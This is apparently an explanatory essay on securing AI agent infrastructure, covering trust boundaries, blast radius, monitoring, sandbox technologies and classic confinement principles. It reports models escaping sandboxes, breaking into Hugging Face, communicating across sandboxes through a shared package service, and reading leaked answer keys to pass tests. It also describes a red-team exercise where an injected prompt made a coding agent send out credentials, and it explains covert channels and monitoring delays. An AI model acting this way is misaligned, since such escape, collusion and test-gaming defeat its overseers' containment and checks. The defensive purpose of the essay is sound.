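# Security engineering for AI infrastructure: trust boundaries, monitoring and containment

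## What AI infrastructure is made of and where its boundaries lie

AI infrastructure consists of the processors, storage and networks that companies use to train, test, host and run AI models, along with the software that assigns jobs to machines. Engineers who secure this infrastructure assume that a model will eventually do something nobody planned. The people who build the infrastructure can limit in advance how much damage such an action could do.

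The damage a chatbot could do was mostly limited to what a person did after reading its text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so its output can run commands on a computer, make web requests or change files. Companies have quickly given agents a great deal of access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from the company that makes Claude, reports that developers there now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. The subject became pressing in July 2026, when models being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

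### The parts

Developers train a model on a *training cluster*, a large group of machines that work together on one job. An orchestrator assigns each workload (one running job, such as a training run, a test or a customer's session) to particular machines, and an identity system controls which people and programs can access it. In 2024 OpenAI described a research cluster built on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using the common orchestrator Kubernetes and Azure's identity service.

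Training produces *model weights*, the files of learned numbers that make up the model, which are kept in *weight storage*. OpenAI points out that the weights must be decrypted and deployed on machines before anyone can use them. One of a laboratory's most valuable assets therefore has to be online, which makes it hard to guard.

An *inference server* loads the model's weights and generates text in response to input text. It does not run commands. The *agent runtime*, also called the harness, sends the model a task, reads the reply, carries out any tool call it contains, and returns the result to the model for another round. If the tool call is a command, the runtime passes it to a *sandbox*, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. A sandbox may be a light wrapper around a single command or a complete virtual machine, and Anthropic documents a range of options between the two.

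Four more components supply the sandbox or keep watch on it:

- The *package store* holds the software libraries that programs download and build upon.
- The *network gateway* handles egress, the traffic that leaves an environment, and usually enforces an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with everything else refused.
- The *credential store* keeps the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems.
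- *Logging* records what happened, so that people can notice trouble and reconstruct it later.

Designers have changed where these parts run. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an older arrangement in which the agent loop and the code it ran shared one container, next to the customer's credentials, and the whole run was lost if the container failed. Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, now keeps the runtime outside the sandbox. The two are connected by an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, which an engineer can use to rebuild a run at any point. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends a similar measure for training, which is to keep agent transcripts in write-once storage so that nobody can later edit them, accidentally or deliberately.

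Training clusters now run agents and sandboxes, as customer-facing systems do, because models are trained with reinforcement learning on practical tasks. A model attempts a task, a grading program scores the attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A coding task needs somewhere to run code, so the cluster has its own sandboxes, package stores and gateways. The Stack reported on a July 2026 talk in which an OpenAI engineer described long-running research agents that staff can save, restore and branch, with sandboxes starting up rapidly as models search for a solution.

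### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a place where data or requests pass between parts of a system that people trust to different degrees, so something must check them there. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives as examples the boundaries between the public internet and a private network, between two virtual machines, and between a user's program and the memory of the kernel (the core of the operating system). A call across a boundary often needs authentication, which establishes who is making the call, and authorisation, which establishes whether they are allowed to make it. The receiving side may also have to validate the data or reject it. To find the boundaries, designers draw a data-flow diagram, with arrows for the data that moves between components and a dashed red line wherever trust changes. According to Microsoft's *Trust boundary*, attackers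 target these boundaries more than anywhere else.

The SEI, a software engineering institute at Carnegie Mellon University, observes that a component can follow a policy about boundaries but cannot specify how far it should be trusted, so the deployer has to decide that. The operator of a model likewise has to decide what actions its output may trigger, however well the model behaves in testing.

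Language models make it unusually hard to separate trusted data from untrusted data. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line through a program that data crosses by being validated, and it lists mixing trusted and untrusted data in one structure as a weakness. A language model's input mixes them by design. The customer's instruction, a file from the repository and the output of the last command all arrive as one run of text, and no known check reliably separates the text that is allowed to instruct the model from the text that is not. Designers therefore have to draw the boundary around the model and treat its output as untrusted. Since August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) has applied this principle to research on its frontier models by requiring stronger isolation for workloads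 that execute model-written code and for any software that an attacker could compromise through the model output it processes.

### Chance times damage

Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Written out for several kinds of failure, with $p_i$ the chance of each and $D_i$ its damage, the expected loss is

$$R = \sum_i p_i D_i$$

The *blast radius* of a component is the most damage it could do if it failed or if somebody took it over, so it is an upper bound on $D$. It depends on what the component can reach, so an engineer can estimate it from the diagram without knowing why the component might fail. The probability $p$ is much harder to estimate, especially for a new model, so the formula is more useful for showing which factor a proposed safeguard affects than for measurement.

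OpenAI divides its safeguards into alignment, monitoring and security measures. Alignment, which means making models behave as intended, acts on $p$. The security measures that matter most here act on $D$ and are called *containment*, meaning technical limits on what a workload can reach that hold regardless of what it tries to do.

*Monitoring* means observing a running workload to detect and respond to trouble. It lowers $p$ when it blocks an action beforehand, and lowers $D$ when it raises an alarm afterwards, because damage then has less time to accumulate. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces something concerning. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent could therefore have about an hour to act even if staff meet both targets, so containment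 has to keep the damage it can do in that time tolerable.

According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance of failure, while growing capability and access have increased the blast radius. These trends are probably connected, since people give more access to a model that rarely errs. Suppose the chance of a bad action falls by a factor of ten while the agent's reach grows from one repository to a thousand. If damage scales with reach, the expected loss rises a hundredfold, even though the model misbehaves less often. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to ship one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the blast radius too high.

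### Three sources of unexpected behaviour

Anthropic distinguishes three ways an agent can cause harm. In *user misuse*, the person in charge directs the agent to do something harmful, either out of malice or through carelessness, such as running a destructive command without understanding it. In *model misbehaviour*, the agent takes a harmful action that no one asked for. Anthropic says it has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. In an *outside attack*, a third party attacks through the tools, files or network connections the agent uses. The attack may be prompt injection, in which text the agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions, or an ordinary break-in to the software around the model.

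More capable models make fewer mistakes, Anthropic writes, but they are better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid, so the middle category does not simply shrink as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* adds that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do on its own, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. A boundary that relies on the model never finding a certain path becomes outdated in the same way.

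The categories are useful for thinking up threats, but they can be impossible to tell apart when an action occurs. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. One of its steps sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The case fits all three categories to some degree, because an attacker wrote the instruction, a careless user delivered it and the model carried it out. Anthropic's classifiers look for departures from what the user wants, but here the request came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor would have done the same as Claude.

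The attack succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, which shows that a safeguard that relies on recognising bad intent can miss the same attack nearly every time. All the attempts used one prompt, so the result does not estimate how often such attacks succeed in general. Two limits would have stopped this one regardless of who wanted the file sent: a file boundary that kept the credentials out of the agent's view, and a network boundary that refused the outgoing request. If a secret never enters the sandbox, it cannot be sent out, whether the attempt comes from a thief, a confused user or a model exceeding its instructions.

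The cause still matters afterwards, when somebody has to decide whether to close an account, retrain a model or patch a program. Logs are of limited help in identifying it. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned document has steered an agent into sending data away, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### What a model tends to do and what it can do

Training, written instructions and classifiers (smaller models that screen inputs or actions) shape what an agent tends to do, while its environment limits what it can do. The best measured results for shaping tendencies are good, but some attacks and unwanted actions still get through. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. The figure rose to between 5 and 6% when an attacker could adapt and try 100 times. A classifier in Claude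 Code that screens actions before they run catches roughly 83% of over-eager ones. Anthropic reported these figures for its own products, and they support its conclusion that model-level protection is not enough on its own.

A limit in the environment holds every time while it is working as designed. A machine with no route to the internet cannot connect on the first attempt or the hundredth. But software enforces most of these limits, so they can fail if that software has a flaw, and an agent with enough skill may find one, as the models did at OpenAI in July 2026. Defence in depth therefore combines several protections so that the system stays protected if one fails. Limits also have to cover each other's gaps. Anthropic explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, while one with unrestricted file access could tamper its way out of the sandbox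 and reach the network.

Which limits matter most depends on the stage of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* prioritizes sandboxed containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once the public has it. This order makes sense because a model in development may not yet have finished its safety and alignment training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes. At that stage, developers can't rely much on the model's own tendencies, so they have to rely mainly on the environment to limit what it can do.

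### A hosted coding agent

Suppose a small software firm connects one private repository to a hosted coding agent and asks it to fix a failing test. This example is based on Claude Code on the web, with the runtime kept outside the sandbox as in Managed Agents.

According to InfoQ (2025), the service first copies the repository to a virtual machine that the provider manages and sets the machine's internet access as the customer has specified. Anthropic states that under the default settings, the session can reach only package registries and other allowlisted domains. The agent then reads the code, installs the libraries it needs, edits files and runs the test until it passes.

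The agent then has to push its work to GitHub, where the firm keeps its code. Anthropic keeps the firm's GitHub credentials encrypted on its own servers and never puts them in the sandboxed virtual machine, which holds only a scoped credential, a token that works only with an intermediary program called a proxy. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the proxy verifies the token, checks that the push goes to the branch configured for the session, attaches the real credential and forwards the request.

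The trust boundaries run around the sandbox and between the services that it depends on.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and agent service | Task and settings in; finished work out | The customer's identity and right to this repository |
| Outside text and the model | Source files, documentation, command output | No complete check exists, so later stages distrust the model's output |
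| Runtime and sandbox | Commands in; results out | Results are data, and the runtime must not execute them |
| Sandbox and host machine | Requests to the kernel or the virtual machine's manager | No access to the host or to other customers' sessions |
| Sandbox and package store | Package names out; code in, which then runs | Where the package came from; that the sandbox can only fetch |
| Sandbox and internet | Web requests out; replies in | The destination, and what the request does there |
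| Sandbox and GitHub | Commits and a scoped token | The token, the repository and the branch |
| All components and the log | Records in | That no workload can alter earlier records |
| Inference server and weight storage | Weights in | That only the inference server can read them |

Microsoft advises designers to challenge the assumptions that authenticated users mean well and that open-source dependencies contain no malicious code. Both could be wrong here, because the customer may be an attacker with a paid account and the package that repairs the test may contain some.

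Even if every check works, this agent can do some harm. It can wreck its copy of the repository, which does little damage, and push bad code to its one branch, which is more serious if the firm merges the code without reading it. It can read any password that a programmer left in the code. It may also be able to send the firm's source code to an approved site that accepts uploads because, as Anthropic came to see it, putting a site on an allowlist grants access to every function the site offers. These harms make up the blast radius of one session, which is probably acceptable to most customers.

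A takeover of a shared service can do more damage than a takeover of one sandbox. Taking over a sandbox exposes the repository of one tenant, meaning one customer among several on the same platform. Taking over the GitHub proxy could expose the credentials of every tenant it serves, and code from a corrupted package store would run in every sandbox that installed it. In August 2026, OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and designed its network controls so that the compromise of one workload or supporting service would not by itself open access to the internet or another internal network. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company kept connections across the boundary for metrics, logging and authentication. Even an environment without internet access needs these connections so that its operators can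 control who uses it and see what it is doing.

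## Principles from shared computers, 1972 to 1988

Most of the rules that engineers now apply to agents date from the years when many people first had to share one computer. Earlier machines served one user at a time, so operators could run each job separately, with whatever precautions it needed. By the mid-1960s manufacturers were selling time-sharing systems, which held several users' programs in memory at once and relied on the operating system to isolate them.

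*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported to the US Air Force on how this change had affected security. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share machines, and many of them wrote their own programs. Operating systems protected themselves against buggy programs, but their designers had planned only for accidents. Anderson's panel was worried about a malicious user, somebody with a legitimate account who writes a program to get around the controls. "Tiger teams" had tried this on several systems, and Anderson knew of no team that had failed. He considered these exercises poor tests, because a failed attack would not have shown that the system was secure.

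An attacker could also get somebody else to run the program. Daniel Edwards, a panel member from the National Security Agency, identified what Anderson calls a *Trojan horse*: a useful program, such as a text editor, that also copies the user's files to a place its author can reach. A coding agent that installs a stranger's software library takes the same risk.

### The reference monitor

The panel's remedy was the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. One can picture its rules as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted actions (read, write, execute) in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that does this checking:

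1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. The system must always invoke it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If a program can alter the mechanism, the checks provide no protection. Any code that runs with the checks suspended becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and small. The third requirement, small size, matters because nobody can certify a mechanism that is too large to examine.

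GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system, met none of the three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read a file the program had to call the supervisor, the privileged part of the operating system, and most of the supervisor ran with that check switched off. Even if the supervisor counted as the reference monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify, and several teams had already broken into it.

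In the hosted coding agent described earlier, the virtual machine's manager, the network gateway and the GitHub proxy share the monitor's work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from universities and companies including Google and Nvidia, accepts this if the parts together check every security-relevant action before it happens and cannot be bypassed. It objects to using a second language model as the monitor, because nobody can specify exactly which actions the model will allow and prove that it will follow that specification. On this reasoning, Claude Code's action classifier is a useful extra layer but not a reference monitor.

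### Eight design principles

Saltzer had worked on Multics, an early time-sharing system, and in 1974 he listed five design principles he saw in it, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012). A year later, Saltzer and Schroeder expanded the list to eight in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They acknowledged that no one knew how to build a large system without flaws. Proving a system secure would require showing that every possible threat had been anticipated. They intended the principles to make flaws fewer and less serious, and offered them as warnings rather than absolute rules.

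*Least privilege* means that every program and user should have only the permissions their job requires. The coding agent has to change one repository, so its token lets it push only to one branch of that repository. This limits the damage from a mistake. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused the permission.

*Fail-safe defaults* means refusing access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If the firm leaves a package registry off its allowlist, the installation fails and a programmer notices within minutes. If the gateway instead allowed every site except those on a blocklist, and the blocklist missed a dangerous one, installations would still work and nobody would have a reason to check the list.

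*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. A sandbox that applied its network rules only after installing packages would break this principle just when unfamiliar code first runs. The principle also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and suspicion of any attempt to save time by reusing an earlier decision. If the firm withdrew the agent's access mid-session, a proxy that had checked the token once and remembered the result would go on accepting pushes.

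*Least common mechanism* means sharing as little as possible between users, because any shared component may carry information from one user to another, and because every user depends on it working correctly. GCOS III, for example, used part of a user's own memory as workspace while looking that user up in its list of names and passwords, then returned the memory without erasing it. The obvious fix was to erase the space after use, but Anderson observed that most users would not pay for the processing time needed to erase all workspace.

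Sharing also has advantages. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a mathematical routine that many users need. One shared copy saves storage and is easy to update, but a user who could overwrite it could disrupt everyone else's work. The hardware should therefore let users read and run the routine but not write to it. The package store in the running example needs the same restriction. Giving every tenant a separate store would be safer still, but it would use more storage and make updates slower.

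The remaining four need less explanation:

- *Economy of mechanism*: keep the protection small and simple. Ordinary use rarely exposes an unwanted path, so somebody has to find it by inspection, and a proxy that handles only GitHub traffic is easier to inspect than one that handles everything.
- *Open design*: security should rest on keys and not on attackers' ignorance of the design. The provider can publish how its sandbox works as long as it guards the credentials.
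- *Separation of privilege*: require two keys where possible. The agent can push to its branch, but a person at the firm has to approve the merge.
- *Psychological acceptability*: make the protection easy to use correctly. The customer should be able to tell from the settings page which sites the agent can reach.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is a problem because restricting permissions has no effect on access that the system doesn't check.

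Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed reliably recording break-ins instead of preventing them, an idea from physical security. They had doubts about it because a clever intruder could erase the record. Write-once logs that the workload cannot reach answer part of that objection, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes such records central to its design.

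### The confinement problem

A reference monitor controls which data a program can read, but the program may still pass on what it has legitimately read. The coding agent, for example, must read the firm's source code to repair the test. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could give data to an untrusted program and be sure that it would not leak the data to the program's owner. He pointed out that bad work leaves wrong answers as evidence, while a leak usually leaves no sign.

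A program is confined if it keeps no memory between calls and calls no other program. Lampson called this total isolation and judged it impractical, because even reading a file involves a call to the supervisor. His weaker rule is that anything the confined program calls must be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. For the coding agent, the package store, the gateway and the GitHub proxy must each be confined or trustworthy, and a trustworthy component must block every path by which data could escape through it.

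Lampson sorted those paths into three groups because they need different remedies.

| Channel | What carries the information | Lampson's remedy | In the coding agent's session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anything the confined program can change and an outsider can read, such as a file, a message or a file lock | Find every such place and separate the two parties, for instance by giving the confined program its own copy | A package cache that several sandboxes can write to |
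| Legitimate | Output the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services | Restrict the output's form and let the customer determine it | The commits it pushes; the package names it requests |
| Covert | Effects never meant to communicate, such as the load on the machine | Have the supervisor control the effect, if necessary by slowing the program or adding needless disk activity | The timing of its requests and its use of a shared processor |

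The file lock shows how easy it is to overlook storage. If a system refuses to open a file that another program is using, then whether the file is free is itself one bit of information, which one program can set and another can read. (Later writers often call this a covert channel as well.)

Closing every channel is hard partly because nobody can be sure of having found them all. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and his own list contained only the ones he had thought of. Legitimate channels raise a different problem, because the agent needs them to do its work. The GitHub proxy fixes the branch, so the agent can't send a message through its choice of branch. But the agent has to supply the contents of the commit, and those could still carry a message.

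Noise doesn't close a covert channel either. Suppose an observer on the same machine reads each one-bit signal wrongly with probability $p = 0.45$, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Information theory gives the most that each signal can reliably carry:

$$C = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.007 \text{ bits}$$

At ten signals a second, a 256-bit encryption key could leak in about an hour, while a 10-megabyte repository would take around 35 years. Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as an easier alternative to closing them. On these figures, that would protect the firm's source code reasonably well but would hardly protect its keys, which is one more reason to keep keys out of the sandbox.

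### The confused deputy

A program can also cause harm with permissions it holds for good reason. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates users' code into machine instructions, kept statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

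The fix was harder than it looks. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, since users had good reasons to name such files and some had legitimate access to the system directory. A list of forbidden files would have needed revising whenever somebody added a sensitive one. Tymshare introduced a system call that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protecting. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

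Hardy concluded that the compiler was acting on authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, with no way to keep them apart. His solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and permits its holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, so the request carries the right to write to that file. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to hand over, so the compiler needs no list of forbidden names. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that capabilities and conventional access control are fundamentally different.

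Tickets also have drawbacks. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that tickets make it harder to tell who is accountable for an action, and that withdrawing one requires an intermediary between the ticket and the object. The GitHub proxy is such an intermediary, so the provider can cancel a session's token there without touching the firm's real credential. The proxy could easily become a confused deputy because it holds credentials for many tenants. Its checks on each push guard against this.

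Capabilities help less when an agent has the right permission but uses it for the wrong person. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the software security company Semgrep, predicts that agents will produce large numbers of confused deputies. Prompt injection is the clearest example, since planted text gets the agent to use the customer's permissions for an attacker.

### What the early designs assumed

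Anderson assumed a hostile user who could run arbitrary code, and Lampson wanted rules that would confine any program, so neither relied on the untrusted program's good behaviour. A model that deliberately attacks its sandbox is therefore the kind of threat they had in mind. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the protections around a model must withstand it just as an operating system's kernel must withstand a hostile process.

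Agents strain other assumptions, starting with the one from 1972 that a person would look for a flaw and then write a program to exploit it. An agent can try a path, read the error message and try another during an ordinary task. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection code inspected line by line because normal use does not include attempts on improper paths, but a persistent agent may well make such attempts in normal use.

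They also discussed the *work factor*, the effort needed to defeat a protection compared with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has $26^4 = 456{,}976$ possibilities. Somebody typing one every five seconds would need 26 days to try them all, and a computer testing a million a second would need less than half a second. For most protections the attacker has to look for a mistake in the implementation, and they thought the time this would take was very difficult to estimate. Any such estimate based on human patience is now probably too high.

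Least privilege depends on somebody knowing what the job requires. That is realistic for a phone app with a fixed purpose, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains, but an agent gets its task in ordinary language and may find halfway through that it needs another library or website. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching permissions to the current task and requiring explicit authorisation for anything beyond it. Much of this is still manual, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that agent providers advise people to switch on tools only as they need them.

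The older designs could also separate permissions from data. Saltzer and Schroeder described a machine in which an extra bit marks each word of memory as either a capability or ordinary data, and no program can turn ordinary data into a capability. A language model's input has no such bit. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposal for an agent operating system, traces its rules to the 1970s principles and describes agents as a new setting for them, partly because data may contain instructions.

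Lampson considered a program that leaks information to its human owner. When a company runs many copies of one model, the receiver may instead be another copy in a separate sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that this happened in the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, where agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared package service, a storage channel in Lampson's terms.

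## Isolation in the cloud, 2006 to 2020

Time-sharing systems mostly put colleagues on the same computer. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computers by the hour through its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), and anyone with a credit card could end up sharing hardware with strangers. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) describes the service three years later, when the smallest machine cost 10 cents an hour. Each customer got a *virtual machine*, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor ran several customers' virtual machines on one physical server.

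Mixing strangers on a server is what makes low prices possible. A provider earns money on average use but has to buy enough hardware for the peaks. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, an Amazon paper, explain that this gap shrinks as more unrelated workloads share a machine, because their peaks rarely coincide. Suppose each of $N$ workloads has average demand $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $z$ reflects how rarely the provider is willing to run short. The capacity it needs for each unit of average demand is roughly

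$$\frac{N\mu + z\sigma\sqrt{N}}{N\mu} = 1 + \frac{z\sigma}{\mu\sqrt{N}}$$

If each workload's demand has a standard deviation equal to its mean ($\sigma = \mu$) and the provider wants enough capacity 99.99% of the time ($z \approx 3.7$), ten independent workloads need 2.2 times their average demand, while a thousand need only 1.12 times. One customer's workloads tend to peak together, so the saving depends on different customers sharing hardware. Providers therefore needed isolation strong enough to separate customers who had no reason to trust each other, with overhead low enough to run thousands of isolated workloads on one server.

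### System-call filters and containers

To use the disk or the network, a program has to ask the kernel through a *system call*. Linux has about 350 system calls (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020, *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*), and a flaw in the kernel's handling of any one of them could give an attacker control of the machine. Most programs need only some of these calls, so a *process sandbox* limits which ones untrusted code can make. Before the code starts, a trusted program gives the kernel a list of permitted calls and arguments, and the kernel refuses everything else. To escape, an attacker must find a flaw in the kernel's handling of a permitted call, or a permitted call that can do more than the list's author realised.

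The list can be very short for a program with one fixed job. Agache and colleagues report that a trivial Linux program needs 15 calls, while a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224. A coding agent has to run whatever compilers and installers a repository requires, so its list would be closer to Ubuntu's.

A container adds two kernel features to the filter. *Namespaces* give a group of processes its own view of the system, with its own files, process list and network connections, so the processes cannot refer to anything in another container. *Control groups* limit how much memory and processor time the group can use. Docker, a widely used container tool, also blocks 44 system calls by default, which leaves about 300 open.

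All containers on a machine share a kernel, so an attacker needs only one usable flaw in that kernel, or in the software that sets up the containers, to escape. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists five vulnerabilities published between 2014 and 2019 that could let code out of a container.

The damage from such a flaw depended on who else was using the kernel. Anjali and colleagues compare two early "serverless" services, in which a customer supplies a short program and the provider finds a machine to run it. Amazon put containers inside virtual machines and gave each virtual machine to a single customer. Microsoft's Azure ran several customers' containers on one kernel, so a kernel flaw could expose customers to each other on Azure but not on Amazon's service.

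### gVisor: a second kernel

Google's gVisor puts another kernel between the program and the host's. This second kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process without special privileges. A system call goes through these steps:

1. gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry answers the call itself if it can. It has its own versions of much of Linux, including network code and temporary file storage.
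3. If the program wants a file from the host, the Sentry asks a separate helper process, the Gofer, to open it.
4. For anything else, the Sentry calls the host kernel through a filter that permits only 53 calls.

In the version that Anjali and colleagues tested, the Sentry supported 237 system calls. Young, Zhu and colleagues note in *The True Cost of Containing* (2019) that the 53 or so calls the Sentry can make to the host exclude the usual ones for opening files and network connections, because attackers so often exploit them. An attacker who takes over the Sentry controls only a heavily restricted process. To reach the host, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the host calls that are still allowed or in the Gofer.

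Young and colleagues measured how much this extra layer slowed operations compared with ordinary Docker containers on the same hardware. A simple system call that the Sentry could handle itself took 2.2 times as long, and large downloads took 2.8 times as long. Opening and closing a file through the Gofer took 518 microseconds instead of 2.4, which is 216 times as long.

If the coding agent's installer opened 20,000 small files, that last difference would add about ten seconds. Opening the same files in the Sentry's internal storage would take about 0.6 seconds in total, so a provider could recover most of the loss by loading common libraries there in advance. Work that rarely calls the kernel hardly slows down. Anjali and colleagues found that a search for prime numbers ran at about the same speed on every platform.

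gVisor's *Performance Guide* separates structural costs, which come with having a second kernel, from implementation costs, which better code can reduce. Networking shows how far better code can go: Anjali and colleagues found that its speed had improved by nearly 800% in under a year. It still reached only 0.8 gigabits per second on a 10-gigabit link. Using the host's network code instead raised this to 3 gigabits, but the Sentry then needed 68 host calls instead of 53.

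The structural overhead matters most for programs that call the kernel often. Engineers at the payments company Ant, writing for gVisor (2021), reported that most of their applications made fewer than 200,000 calls a second. If each were a simple call that took the extra 0.34 microseconds Young and colleagues measured, an application's overhead would be at most 7% of one processor core. Calls that the Sentry has to pass to the host take much longer.

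### Virtual machines and Firecracker

A virtual machine relies on the processor to enforce the boundary. The guest (the system inside) has its own kernel and memory map, and the processor stops it from reaching anything outside that map. When the guest needs something from outside, such as a disk write, the processor pauses it and hands control to the hypervisor. On Linux the hypervisor is usually KVM, a part of the host kernel. A separate program, the *virtual machine monitor*, then imitates the disk or other device.

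The design treats the guest kernel as untrusted, so an attacker who takes over that kernel is still confined to the virtual machine. To escape, the attacker must exploit a flaw in the monitor, the hypervisor or the processor.

QEMU, the usual monitor for KVM, has over 1.4 million lines of code and emulates more than 40 devices, so it would not meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the whole mechanism. It was also inefficient for small jobs. QEMU added about 131 MB of memory for each virtual machine, while programs on Lambda, Amazon's serverless service, could use as little as 128 MB. Virtual machines also typically took seconds to start.

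Amazon wrote Firecracker, a monitor for small, fast-starting virtual machines called microVMs, and released it as open source in late 2018. Agache and colleagues kept KVM but replaced QEMU with about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. They kept only a few devices, including a network card and a disk. The guest manages its own files on that disk, which keeps the host's large and complex file-system code out of the guest's reach. They also removed support for graphics processors, so the 2020 design suited an agent's sandbox much better than an inference server.

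Before the guest starts, a program called the *jailer* puts the monitor in a sandbox with its own namespaces and a system call filter. The filter permits 24 calls according to the paper, while Anjali and colleagues count 36 in the version they tested. An attacker who compromises the monitor is still inside the jailer's sandbox. A flaw in KVM would be more serious, because KVM runs in the host kernel and the jailer cannot contain it.

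The paper reports a start-up time of under 125 milliseconds. In a test with 50 microVMs starting at once, 99% of those configured in advance started within 146 milliseconds. Much of the speed comes from a stripped-down guest kernel, since Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer. Firecracker's memory overhead was about 3 MB per microVM. Counting memory overhead, a server with 1 TB of memory would have room for about 7,600 of the smallest Lambda programs with Firecracker and 3,900 with QEMU.

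Disk performance was much worse. Firecracker managed about 13,000 small reads a second on a disk capable of 340,000. It also did not make sure written data had reached the disk, so a crash could lose recent work. Such a loss matters little in a sandbox that the provider discards after the session.

Even a 125-millisecond start-up time was too long for some Lambda users, so Amazon keeps a few microVMs already running. The average number it needs is the rate of new requests multiplied by the start-up time. For eight requests a second, that is $8 \times 0.125 = 1$. With a three-second start-up time, it would be 24, all using memory while idle.

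Lambda also reuses a microVM for up to 12 hours, but only for calls to the same customer program. If one call leaves data behind, only later calls to that program can read it. GCOS III had no such protection when it returned memory without erasing the password list.

### Comparing the mechanisms

The table counts the host system calls available to the outermost process an attacker would control. That process is the program itself in a filter or container, the Sentry in gVisor, and the monitor in a virtual machine.

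| Mechanism | What an attacker must break to reach the host | Host system calls open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host kernel, through a permitted call | As many as the program needs, from about 15 | Very little, but a program fails if it needs a blocked call |
| Container | The host kernel or the container software | All but 44 of about 350 | A simple call takes about a third longer than without a container |
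| gVisor | The Sentry, then the host kernel or the Gofer | 53, or 68 with the host's network code | 2.2 times a container's time for a simple call; 216 times for opening a host file |
| Virtual machine with QEMU | QEMU, KVM or the processor | Up to 270 | About 131 MB each; typically seconds to start |
| Firecracker microVM | The monitor and then the jailer's sandbox, or else KVM or the processor | 24 to 36 | About 3 MB each; about 125 milliseconds to start; slow disk reads |

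The number of system calls left open is an imperfect measure of security. Anjali and colleagues ran the same four kinds of work on each platform and recorded which lines of the host kernel ran. The count was 63,163 lines for plain Linux with no isolation, 77,392 for Firecracker, 90,595 for containers and 91,161 for gVisor. Firecracker and gVisor move work out of the host kernel, yet both ran more of its code than plain Linux did, partly because virtualisation needs kernel code of its own.

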